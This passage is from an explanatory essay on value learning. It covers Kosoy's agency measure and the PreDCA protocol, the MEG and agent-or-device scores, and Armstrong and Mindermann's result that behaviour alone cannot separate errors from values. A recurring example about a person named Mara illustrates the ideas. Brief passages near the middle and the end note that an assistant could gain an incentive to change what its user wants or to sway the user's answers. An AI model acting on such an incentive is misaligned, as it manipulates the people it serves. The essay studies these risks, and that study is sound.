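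The penalty can also remove part of what people value. Happiness defined by certain chemical states in the brain is probably simpler to describe than happiness as people would understand it after long reflection. An ordinary person's behaviour may serve both about equally well, since the two rarely conflict in everyday life. The formula would then favour the chemical definition. A machine much more capable than people could pursue that goal by keeping everyone drugged, which would prevent the happiness people would endorse after reflection.

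Both arguments depend on the lengths of descriptions that nobody has written. They also concern different features of behaviour, so the penalty might remove both many biases and some subtle values. Observing more ordinary behaviour would not help much if the two goals lead to the same acts. The observer would need to see situations where the goals lead to different choices, such as whether to accept permanent sedation in exchange for feeling happy.

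### Recovering beliefs and values together

ADAM searches for a prior as well as a utility function, so it has to deal with the problem that either a strange taste or a false belief could explain why the coffee drinker adds salt. Kosoy answers that an observer who knows neither the beliefs nor the values should probably try to recover only their product.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, are deciding whether to watch another episode, and neither knows whether short nights harm them. Ana thinks harm and no harm are equally likely. If short nights are harmful, going to bed is better by 12 units; if not, watching is better by 8. Ben thinks the probability of harm is only one in five, but his stakes are 30 units if short nights are harmful and 5 if they are not. Multiplying probability by utility gives the same two numbers for both:

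| | Going to bed, if short nights are harmful | Watching, if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | ½ · 12 = 6 | ½ · 8 = 4 |
| Ben | ⅕ · 30 = 6 | ⅘ · 5 = 4 |

Ana and Ben both go to bed. If they see a study whose result is twice as likely if short nights are harmless, the comparison becomes 6 against 8, and both watch. Any other evidence also shifts their comparisons equally, so an observer cannot tell from choices of this kind which of them has the stronger belief and which has the larger stakes.

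An assistant does not need to separate the two if it starts from the person's own beliefs and updates them on any further evidence it has. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes this approach, defining a well-aligned AI as one that maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. The AI can still achieve more than the user because it can gather more evidence.

The ambiguity matters if the assistant replaces the person's starting beliefs with its own. Suppose it puts the probability of harm at one in three. For Ana, going to bed is worth 4 and watching 5.3, so she should watch. For Ben, going to bed is worth 10 and watching 3.3, so he should go to bed. An assistant that has only the products cannot determine whether to recommend watching or going to bed.

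### Pursuing the same goals better

Kosoy contrasts superimitation with most inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to match the person or to improve on them only by removing noise.

Superimitation has a central difficulty. Kosoy expects that an observer can infer an agent's utility function almost perfectly only as g grows without limit. But an agent with unlimited g already behaves optimally, so an imitator with the same abilities cannot improve on it. When g is finite, an imitator could improve on the agent, but the inferred utility function is inexact, and the harm from this error may cancel the benefit of pursuing the goal more effectively.

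The imitator therefore needs an advantage over the person. Kosoy considers giving it more actions or more information. One problem is that a utility function defined on a person's experiences does not transfer easily to a machine. If Mara values the experience of waking up rested, an assistant would not help her by receiving the same signals itself.

Kosoy prefers to give the imitator more computing power. In her theory of metacognitive agents, an agent can run programs and learn from their outputs, as well as act on the outside world. The imitator could run those programs faster than the person, or run some that the person cannot run at all. In Mara's case, it might calculate how a late night would affect the following week, which she is too tired to work out at eleven. This approach suits errors that come from limited thought, but it does not settle what to do if Mara completes the calculation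 and still wants something different at night than in the morning.

Kosoy suspected in an earlier outline that finite agency leaves the utility function somewhat ambiguous, and thought an arbitrary choice or a cautious rule could probably resolve this. An arbitrary choice would do little harm if the remaining candidates recommended similar actions. But if the candidates were television and sleep, Mara could lose either her evenings or her rest. A cautious rule might do better by avoiding actions that are very bad under either candidate, such as making her lock unbreakable.

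### Finding the person whose values count

Kosoy proposed a protocol for putting these ideas into an AI. She first called it PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), then Physicalist Superimitation and later Computational Superimitation. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it identifies the agents, selects the user and infers the user's utility function. It discards hypotheses that contain no user or more than one. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using the utility function it inferred under each hypothesis.

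Kosoy identifies agents using another of her theories, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which specifies the programs running in a hypothetical universe. Roughly, a program is running if the universe would look different had the program produced a different output. The agency measure then separates agents from other programs.

The protocol needs the program because the agency score depends on a whole policy. A record of Mara's behaviour shows what she did with her lock and her television, but not what she would have done with a different lock. The program that produces her behaviour determines both. It is also unclear what counts as a person's behaviour. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers muscle movements, electrical activity at the surface of the brain and a person's inner monologue as possibilities. Kosoy suspects that a metacognitive version of ADAM would treat some mental life as input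 and output. Mara's guilt or her thoughts about tomorrow could then be evidence about her goals, even if they never changed what she did.

PreDCA uses g a second time to pick out the user. The user should interact closely with the AI, for example by sitting at its keyboard, and have a level of agency in the human range. The upper limit is meant to exclude a superintelligence that, under some hypotheses, simulates the AI's whole world and poses as its user. A lower limit could exclude simpler creatures. Kosoy warns that a badly set threshold, or another agent in the room, could lead the AI to pick the wrong user.

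Once the AI has found the user, it infers their values only from the user as they were before it began to influence them. This removes an incentive to change what the user wants, because a later change would not alter the utility function the AI pursues. But if Mara later decided, without prompting, that she cared less about sleep, the AI would take this into account only if her earlier values included respect for such changes of mind.

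In the original form of the physicalist theory, an agent also could not place negative value on the running of a computation. This is a serious limitation for human values, because people want there to be less suffering, which would be a kind of computation in this theory. Kosoy, who described the restriction as by far the biggest problem with the framework, has since proposed a solution.

### What remains to be proved and tested

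No computer can carry out the method exactly as Kosoy defines it. K is uncomputable because no general procedure can find the shortest program that computes a given function, and the prior over all computable environments is also uncomputable. Kosoy intends to replace both with versions a real machine could compute, but she has not yet found a suitable prior. Approximations might be good enough, as they are in other areas of statistics, but no one knows how much they would change the inferred goals.

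No one has proved that the method recovers a person's values. Contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kosoy conjectures that highly agentic policies have nearly unique goals, but her 2023 statement of the conjecture was false and she has not settled on a replacement. She was optimistic that her definition of g was close to correct. She was much less confident in the formula for inferring the utility function, which she called her best guess after thinking about it for a short time. She wrote that she would be more confident if a set of theorems showed that the formula behaves as it intuitively should.

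Soto considers the theory's most important requirement to be that it gives common-sense answers when applied to messy real situations. Nobody has yet applied it to people in this way or calculated g for a human being, so the range of human g values that PreDCA would use to recognise its user is unknown. Kosoy describes the protocol as an informal model that still has to become a rigorous toy model and then a realistic one. She expected the step from there to real-world demonstrations to take many people many years.

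Her later review of the agenda reports progress on learning theory, metacognitive agents and bargaining between agents, but no new results about ADAM or inferring human utility functions. Other researchers have meanwhile computed simpler measures of agency in small artificial environments, where they can list the policies and check the answers.

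## Degrees of agency that have been computed

Researchers have calculated degrees of agency by replacing Kosoy's search over all programs with a few possible goals, a small world and a rule for how an agent makes mistakes. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this approach to estimate the probability that a moving object is pursuing a goal at all.

### Goal-seekers and mechanisms

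The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people can explain the same system by its workings or by its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because that desire would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A mechanical description of the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would be a long list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A thermostat is borderline, because the mechanical description "heat when the room is cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

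Orseau and colleagues make the two kinds of explanation compete. A device is a rule that turns inputs into actions, and an agent is a goal with a rate of mistakes. M_d is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the devices considered, and M_g is the same average over all the agents. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The agents follow an epsilon-greedy rule: they take a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise choose among the rest at random. Every mistake is therefore equally likely, however much it costs. The observer does not need to know ε, because the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. For T choices between two options, k of which serve the goal, the average is

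P(actions | goal) = 1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k successes among T choices.

### Paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favored the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The odds for an agent rose to about 98,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. That balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was strong evidence of a goal, despite the detours. Both explanations fitted a hundred random moves badly, and the method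 gave the device explanation a probability of 92 percent.

On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. If agents could have only one fixed goal, the device explanation was about a trillion times as likely as the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals, with a probability that shrinks as the path gets longer, and the agent explanation became about 700 trillion times as likely as the device explanation. The path was the same in both calculations, so the difference in results came entirely from the observer's assumptions about whether and how agents change goals.

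Mara's twenty choices look more like those of a device. Suppose her possible goals are sleep and television, and a device can respond only to the time of day. Thirteen of her choices serve sleep and seven serve television, and the formula gives this record a probability of 1 in 1,627,920 under either goal. The two goals tie because ε can exceed one half, so a person who usually chooses sleep could want television and usually fail to choose it. A device can have separate habits for mornings and evenings, which raises the probability to 1 in 14,520. The odds are therefore 112 to 1 that Mara is a device.

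Letting Mara change goals would not help, because she would have to do so thirteen or fourteen times in twenty choices, and the method assumes that changes are rare. Adding "lock in the morning, watch at night" to the list of goals cuts the odds to about 5 to 1. A person with a regular temptation can look like a mechanism to an observer whose model of agents leaves temptation out, so none of this is evidence that Mara lacks goals.

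### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure agency on a continuous scale. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the amount by which a utility function improves predictions of behaviour over uniform guessing. The predictions come from the Boltzmann model, with whatever β fits best:

MEG(π, U) = max over β of the average, under π, of Σₜ [log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/nₜ)]

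Here π is the policy the agent follows, and π_β is the Boltzmann policy for the utility function U. At step t the agent is in situation sₜ, has nₜ options and takes action aₜ.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, a gap of 2. The odds of 4 to 1 equal exp(2β), so the best-fitting β is ln 2, or about 0.69. Under this model, the mouse's choice carries 0.72 bits of surprise on average, compared with 1 bit under uniform guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that moved at random would score 0.

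The parameter β cannot measure agency by itself. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that behaviour does not determine β separately from the scale of the rewards. If cheese were worth 10 and no cheese −10, the mouse's β would be a tenth as large, but its MEG score would still be 0.28 bits.

When the goal is unknown, the observer takes the highest score in a family of utility functions:

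MEG(π, family) = max over U in the family of MEG(π, U)

The family of utility functions might contain every way of valuing cheese and its absence, or every function that a certain neural network can represent. In the second case, a program adjusts the network and β together to improve the predictions. The program may miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound on the degree of agency.

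The score depends heavily on the family of utility functions. If the family includes functions that reward particular actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as "do exactly what Mara did" fits Mara perfectly. Kosoy prevents this by penalizing complexity, while MacDermott and colleagues restrict what the utility function can depend on, for example to the squares the mouse visits.

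### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for simulated walkers on a grid of four rows and ten columns. The walker starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and wind sometimes pushes the walker towards the cliff. Each step on the goal square earns 10 points, each step on the cliff loses 10, and every other step loses 1. The scores below use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

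In one experiment, the walker always took the best action, and the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then to 16.8, before rising to 18.9. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When the program searched for a utility function instead of being given the true reward, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the walker always went to the nearest part of the goal and so appeared to want only that part.

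In the other experiment, the walker took a random action some of the time. With 10 percent random actions, it scored 2.4 for the reward it was built to pursue, but 26.1 for the utility function the program found. Both scores were close to zero once most actions were random.

The low score of 2.4 probably reflects a mismatch between two error models. The walker made serious mistakes as readily as minor ones, and mistakes beside a cliff can be very serious. A Boltzmann chooser would make such mistakes often only if its β were low, which would also make its choices more random everywhere else. A different utility function, perhaps one in which the cliff is less bad, can fit the same mistakes with a higher β. An observer who picked the goal with the highest score would then treat some of the walker's mistakes as part of what it wanted.

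### Agency as a fitted noise level

Both methods measure agency through an error model. One uses epsilon-greedy choice, and the other, MEG, uses Boltzmann choice. MEG depends on its error model especially directly, because its fitting procedure raises β as long as the real agent gets more utility than the Boltzmann chooser and stops when they get the same. For a given utility function, a person therefore has limited agency if their best-fitting β is low, and the MEG score converts that noise level into bits.

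The computed degree of agency depends on the error model. In the present-bias example, Mara's utilities are 6 for an episode and 10 for being rested. Under the Boltzmann model, her twenty choices score 1.3 bits. If the observer instead uses the present-biased planner, which halves the value of anything in the future, and refits β, the score rises to 9.9 bits with the same utilities and choices. So a limited-agency account that measures agency this way still requires choosing an error model.

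### Scoring achievement instead

Kosoy's g is instead based on how often a random policy would do at least as well, so it needs no rule for how people make mistakes. *Measuring Optimization Power*, an earlier essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Getting the second-best of eight outcomes puts someone in the top quarter, which scores 2 bits.

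Achievement scores need a default distribution that specifies what would happen by chance. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay on such scores, one reader objected that finding the right default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in a city than in a desert, but a default that reflects this difference already contains most of what the score was supposed to measure.

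With random guessing as the default, achievement and prediction give similar results in the examples used so far:

| Behaviour | Possible goal | Chance-based score | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 40 of 40 correct | Correct answers | 80 bits | 80 bits |
| Student, 30 of 40 correct | Correct answers | 34.3 bits | 31.7 bits |
| Mara, 17 of 20 matches | Lock in the morning, watch at night | 9.60 bits | 7.80 bits |
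| Mara, 13 of 20 matches | Sleep | 2.93 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Mara, 7 of 20 matches | Television | 0.09 bits | 1.32 bits |

The last row differs because MEG allows β to be negative, so reliably avoiding a goal scores as highly as reliably pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative in such cases.

The two scores are similar in the other rows because, of all the policies that reach a given average utility, the Boltzmann policy is the closest to uniform guessing. For separate choices like these, the probability of doing as well by guessing is therefore at most 2^(−MEG), with MEG in bits, provided the person does better than average. Over a long series of similar choices, the two scores per choice become equal. Choosing the Boltzmann model is in effect the same as choosing uniform guessing as the default for comparison.

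Kosoy's full proposal avoids this equivalence by drawing its random policies from short programs. MEG does not avoid it, so if the light's colour may count as a goal, the traffic light stuck on red again scores the full 20 bits. *Agents and Devices* handles this case better, because the simple device "stay red" explains the light as well as the goal does, and the probability of agency stays at one half. The competing devices partly serve the same purpose as Kosoy's short programs, and they can be computed if the observer considers only a limited class of them.

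### Whose goal, and how specific

An agent can score highly for a goal it values only as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as highly for the step as for the outcome, when the observer considers every utility function over each. Suppose Mara wants to do well at work, and going to bed early affects her work only by making her rested. She would score at least as highly for being rested as for working well. An assistant that assumed the goal with the higher score was her final goal might keep her in bed on the morning of an important meeting.

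Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the related problem of how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that a score like MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. They also object that the model treats everything outside the agent as chance, although people constantly respond to one another's decisions.

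In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle. They prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and environment. Even a stuck traffic light therefore counts as perfectly rational for some goal. *Agents and Devices*, which McGregor also co-wrote, avoids this result only by giving some goals and devices more prior weight than others. These objections count against treating a person's score as a fact about the person, like height, though the scores can still be useful for comparing two goals in a fixed setting.

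Scoring people is also difficult in practice because MEG requires the observer to try out other policies in the same environment. A record of what someone did is not enough. The Mara calculations avoid this problem only by assuming what each of her choices leads to.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have calculated MEG or the agent-or-device probability for people or animals. The closest studies infer rewards but do not measure agency. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed 159 recordings of mice exploring an arena and found a correlation of about 0.3 between inferred rewards and measured dopamine. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovered rewards from mice in a maze.

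Researchers have scored how goal-directed language models are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a model's moves through a grid became less optimal as the grid got larger and had more obstacles. This could mean that the model pursued the goal less strongly or that the problem was harder. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these explanations by first testing the model's relevant abilities. Its score is 0 for random performance and 1 for the best performance those abilities allow, so a model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower it can.

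The same design might work for people. A researcher could test someone's memory and planning separately, then estimate how fully they use those abilities to pursue a given goal. This would not require assuming how the seriousness of a mistake affects how often people make it, but the researcher would have to know which abilities matter. In Mara's case, the researcher would have to decide whether she lacks the ability to resist the next episode or chooses not to use it.

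## Whether behaviour alone can separate errors from values

Twenty choices are very little evidence, but more data would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer could not tell what Mara wants even by knowing her whole policy, which covers what she would do with any lock, on any evening, after anything that might have happened to her.

### One policy, many explanations

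A planner and a reward function together explain Mara's behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into her policy. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and always does what Mara does, so every reward function belongs to some pair that explains her behaviour.

Some of these pairs are easy to describe. One combines a planner that always takes the act with the highest reward and the reward function

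R(s, a) = 1 if Mara would do a in situation s, and 0 otherwise

The table compares this pair with a sensible explanation and three other contrived ones.

| What Mara wants | How she plans | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | She gives too much weight to whatever is near | Help her get to bed |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Change nothing |
| Nothing | She would act the same way whatever she wanted | Anything, since it makes no difference to her |
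| Not to do what she does | As badly as possible | Stop her from doing it |
| To be tired | She gives too much weight to whatever is near, and aims at the opposite of what she wants | Keep her awake |

All five explanations predict the same act in every situation, so no test of Mara's behaviour could tell them apart. Other ambiguities in value inference are milder. Doubling every reward leaves preferences unchanged. If someone plans perfectly, an observer can learn more about their rewards by watching them in more environments. If the observer doesn't know how the person plans, watching them in more environments may not help.

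The assistant also cannot rule out high regret by acting cautiously. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the assistant must either lock or unlock the television, and each option is worth between −1 and 1 to Mara. The largest possible regret is 2, when the assistant picks an option worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other rule lowers it further.

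Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is can establish what ought to be. Mara's policy is a fact about what she does. To infer what would be good for her, the observer also needs a premise about how her acts relate to her wants.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Most people would reject the last four explanations as contrived. Scientists often deal with contrived theories by preferring simple ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference would favour the contrived pairs here. An observer could apply it by halving a pair's prior probability for every extra bit in its shortest description.

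Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces Mara's policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The contrived pairs consist of that program and a few instructions, such as "give one point for whatever this program does", so they are barely longer than the program itself. Suppose Mara's policy takes a million bits and the instructions take 100. A sensible pair also has to specify which parts of her policy are mistakes. If that takes 1,000 bits beyond the policy itself, the contrived pair starts out 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable. No observation can change those odds, since both pairs predict the same behaviour.

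Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair needs the extra bits, and they offer reasons but no proof. They point out that people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are irrational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same acts differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued with them. Such disagreements would be harder to explain if the behaviour settled the matter. But we can't tell from them how many bits it takes to judge what is irrational, and a short rule that nobody has found might still produce sensible judgements.

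The explanation that Mara wants to be tired does not depend on this conjecture. Reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner minimise reward takes only a few extra bits to describe. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether Mara wants sleep or wants to avoid it.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann also count running time, but a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Stuart Armstrong's *What does an imperfect agent want?* (2016) suggested deciding in advance how complex human values are and looking for the best fit at that level of complexity. This would exclude the explanation that Mara wants nothing, but it would not help separate a reward function from its negative, because the two are about equally complex. Someone could also design a programming language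 in which the sensible pair has the shortest description, but they would first have to know which pair is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs that observation cannot supply about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The Boltzmann model includes the assumption that β is positive, meaning that people choose better options more often. This excludes the Mara who plans as badly as possible, but not the Mara who wants to do exactly what she does, unless the observer also limits what a reward function can depend on.

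### Perfect prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion less formally. In Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he examines a plan for building helpful AI: observe what users say and do, infer their preferences, and try to make the world better by those preferences. He then sets aside the practical obstacles by assuming that the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

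Christiano argues that machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, which cannot help here because the table already predicts everything Mara does. A machine that acted on a perfect model of Mara would only copy her. To do better, it needs an error model to specify which parts of her behaviour to discard. But two error models that predict her equally well can differ on what to discard, so we cannot choose between them by accuracy. Christiano doubts that describing human mistakes is any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole.

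He doesn't expect brain science to supply the answer either. He thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, it is most likely something like reproductive success, and few people would want an assistant to pursue that for them.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they work for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have much wider effects and an assistant would have to do better than any expert.

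One reader of the essay suggested treating people as planners with limited computing power. Someone who must name a distant digit of pi or lose a foot will probably get the digit wrong. The same person will not choose to lose a foot when asked directly, so the observer can attribute the wrong answer to the difficulty of the calculation. This works because one choice is much easier than the other. For Mara, going to bed at night is not a much harder problem than setting a lock in the morning, so the observer cannot use difficulty alone to decide which choice to trust.

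### Kosoy's reply

In *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann, arguing that an observer can infer an agent's goal from its policy if the agent is capable enough. Her measure of agency scores a goal by taking the length of the shortest program that serves the goal at least as well as the agent does, then subtracting the length of the goal's description.

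The contrived explanations of Mara all fail this test. The goal of doing exactly what she does scores about zero, because its description has to contain her whole policy. If she wants nothing, every policy does equally well, including the shortest, so the score is again about zero. If she wants to avoid doing what she does, every policy does at least as well as hers, so the score is negative. And if she is good at getting rest, a short program that never sends her to bed achieves the goal of being tired better than her own policy does.

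None of this contradicts the theorem, which allows the planner to be anything. Kosoy's measure allows only planners that serve the person's goal better than short programs do. This is also a normative assumption, and although it is mild, it can fail. Suppose someone with insomnia goes to bed earlier and earlier, and lies awake longer as a result. They would sleep better by following a short program, such as going to bed at eleven every night. By Kosoy's measure, their behaviour would therefore be no evidence that they want sleep, even though they want it badly.

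Another difficulty is that skilled agents can score low if only program length counts. A reader of the agenda pointed out that a program that searches for the best action can be very short. In chess, for example, a short program could play perfectly by trying every line of play to the end, if it had enough time, so no chess player could score much for the goal of winning. Kosoy agreed that this was important. She expects the version without limits on computation to serve only as a toy model, and thinks a realistic version must also count computation, as her 2020 definition did.

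### When a bias scores better than a value

Even after the contrived explanations are removed, an assistant still needs the measure to distinguish a value from a simple, persistent bias. A numerical example suggests that the measure can confuse the two, and that it performs worst when the bias is very harmful to the person.

Suppose the Mara who gave up afternoon coffee and found a quieter room has made five such arrangements, ignoring the lock. Each takes 100 bits to program and gains her as much rest as she loses by watching television at night. A program that makes four such arrangements and always goes to bed on time gets as much rest as she does, so matching her at the goal of rest takes about 400 bits.

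Another possible goal is "rest, plus a bonus for late television", where the bonus outweighs the lost rest. A program that matches Mara at this goal needs all five arrangements and the television, which takes at least 500 bits. If the bonus adds 10 bits to the goal's description, this goal scores at least 90 bits more than plain rest, so the observer would conclude that Mara values her late nights.

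If television reduced her rest by less than any one arrangement adds, a program would need all five arrangements to match her at either goal, and the two goals would score about the same. The measure is therefore more likely to count a bias as a value when the bias does more damage, and those are the biases people most need help with.

Counting the computation a program needs would help with some errors. If avoiding a mistake takes a lot of computation, as it often does in chess, the observer can explain the mistake by the player's limited resources. But going to bed at eleven takes almost no computation, so limited resources would not explain why someone mistakenly stays up later.

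### Whether capable agents have only one goal

Kosoy hopes that the ambiguity shrinks as agents become more capable. In 2020 she conjectured that if a highly intelligent policy serves two goals well, a policy that is best for one is also nearly best for the other. If so, an assistant could pursue either goal without doing much harm. She later wrote that she thought the formal statement was false, though another version might work.

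Kosoy's 2023 conjecture states that in the extreme case where one policy is the best possible for two goals, the goals must be the same up to a change of scale, at least among similar futures. In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, the reader Frank_R asked what would happen if the utility changed slightly somewhere the agent never goes. In Go, for instance, rating one strange position at −1.01 instead of −1 should not change how the best player plays. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", because the second goal could match the first everywhere except after an action the agent never takes, where it could be zero.

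This matters because an assistant may put people in situations they would not have reached themselves. If Mara has never been able to afford a year without work, her behaviour may reveal little about how she would value one. A capable assistant could make one possible, and would then have to rely on this untested part of her utility function.

Kosoy suggested several repairs. One compares the goals only along paths the agent takes, but she noted that this might be too weak for superimitation. Another requires the agent to act optimally even in situations it would never reach, but she did not know how to extend this to agents with finite g, such as people.

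A third repair lets utility depend only on what the agent observes. Another reader found a counterexample in which an agent wants an unbroken run of good signals. A run of k signals is worth 1 − 2⁻ᵏ under one goal and 1 − 3⁻ᵏ under the other. The same policy is best for both goals, but they lead to different choices when the agent can gamble. In one such case, the agent can take one signal for certain or a 70 percent chance of two signals, with none otherwise. An agent with the first goal would gamble, since 0.7 · 0.75 = 0.525 is more than 0.5, but an agent with the second would not, since 0.7 · 0.89 = 0.62 is less than 0.67. The best policy in the counterexample is very simple, so the agent has a low agency score. The reader suspected that the problem persists at infinite g but had no example.

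Even a correct theorem of this kind would support few conclusions about Mara without a further result for finite g. Kosoy remarks that there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock. People are somewhere between a rock and a perfect agent, and nobody knows how quickly the ambiguity shrinks from the first to the second.

### Learning the planner from examples

An observer could try to learn the planner instead of assuming a particular one. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), using a neural network that predicts behaviour from a reward function. They still needed a normative assumption, and they tried two.

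One algorithm assumes the observer knows the person's reward function in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then holds it fixed and looks for the rewards that best explain behaviour in other tasks. The other algorithm assumes people are close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a good planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version of this work a promising first try.

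Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated people in small grid worlds, some of them present-biased, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated planning, and its approximation errors far outweighed the gain. Better networks might reduce those errors, so the result reflects the limits of the tools available in 2019 more than a problem with learning the planner.

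The assumptions limit the idea. Knowing some rewards weakens the theorem, because the observer can see how the planner acts on them. But to use the planner on other tasks, the observer must assume that people make the same mistakes in both kinds of task. Starting from a good planner avoids the explanation that Mara plans as badly as possible, but it favours explanations in which she makes small mistakes. If she has a large bias, the program can often fit her behaviour by changing its estimate of her rewards and changing the planner less.

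### People whose mistakes fade

Even when a person's mistakes disappear with practice, an observer can't count on learning all of that person's values by waiting. A no-regret learner is someone whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer can count on finding only such a learner's best option, and can do so by guessing that the latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most one unit more than the learner's own.

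A viewer who picks a thriller every time has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, but also has none if every genre is worth the same. Observing more of these choices will not distinguish the two cases. When no thrillers are available and an assistant has to choose something else, the viewer's past choices will not show whether the viewer is worse off without a thriller.

If the viewer's choices instead approach the Boltzmann model, the less popular genres become informative. Suppose the viewer picks thrillers 60 times, comedies 30 times and documentaries 10 times. With β set to 1, the estimated value of thrillers is higher than that of comedies by ln 2, or 0.69, and comedies are higher than documentaries by ln 3, or 1.10. These estimates are less reliable for genres the viewer rarely picks. One more documentary would raise the relative value of documentaries by about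 0.10, but if the viewer had picked only one, a second would raise it by 0.69.

Both assumptions rule out a mistake that never fades. If Mara prefers sleep but never changes her habits, her late nights are such a mistake, and an observer who made either assumption would wrongly conclude that she prefers television.

### What further evidence can add

Given a normative assumption, behaviour in other situations can be very informative. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house against Bob. Only one hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, and two opposite goals could explain why. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand.

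For most people, seeing Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would settle whether she wants money or Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but note that drawing this conclusion requires many assumptions about how Alice thinks. A record of her thoughts might also help, since she would attend to the cards if she wanted money and to Bob's behaviour if she wanted him. The observer would then have to know which events in her brain represent the cards.

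Several kinds of evidence could help in Mara's case, but each depends on its own assumption. Choosing sleep when asked a day ahead suggests that she values it more only if distance improves her judgement. People can also misjudge from a distance, for instance by forgetting how much they will enjoy an evening. Her lock supports the same conclusion if she sets it because she foresees a mistake, but not if she sets it out of guilt. The two also overlap, because both rely on trusting what she wants in advance over what she wants at the time.

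Regret is a more independent check because it comes afterwards. Suppose Mara expresses regret the morning after each of her seven late nights. If she would do so 80 percent of the time when she values sleep and 40 percent when she values television, the seven regrets are 2⁷, or 128, times as likely if she values sleep. But if tiredness would make her express regret 80 percent of the time in either case, they are equally likely whichever she values. The observer cannot learn from her late nights which of these assumptions is right.

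People's statements about their own mistakes are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's answers about their values, and that people overlook some of their own biases. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2016 that if an assistant treats such answers as the definition of what a person wants, it has an incentive to influence the answers, which may be easier than helping the person.

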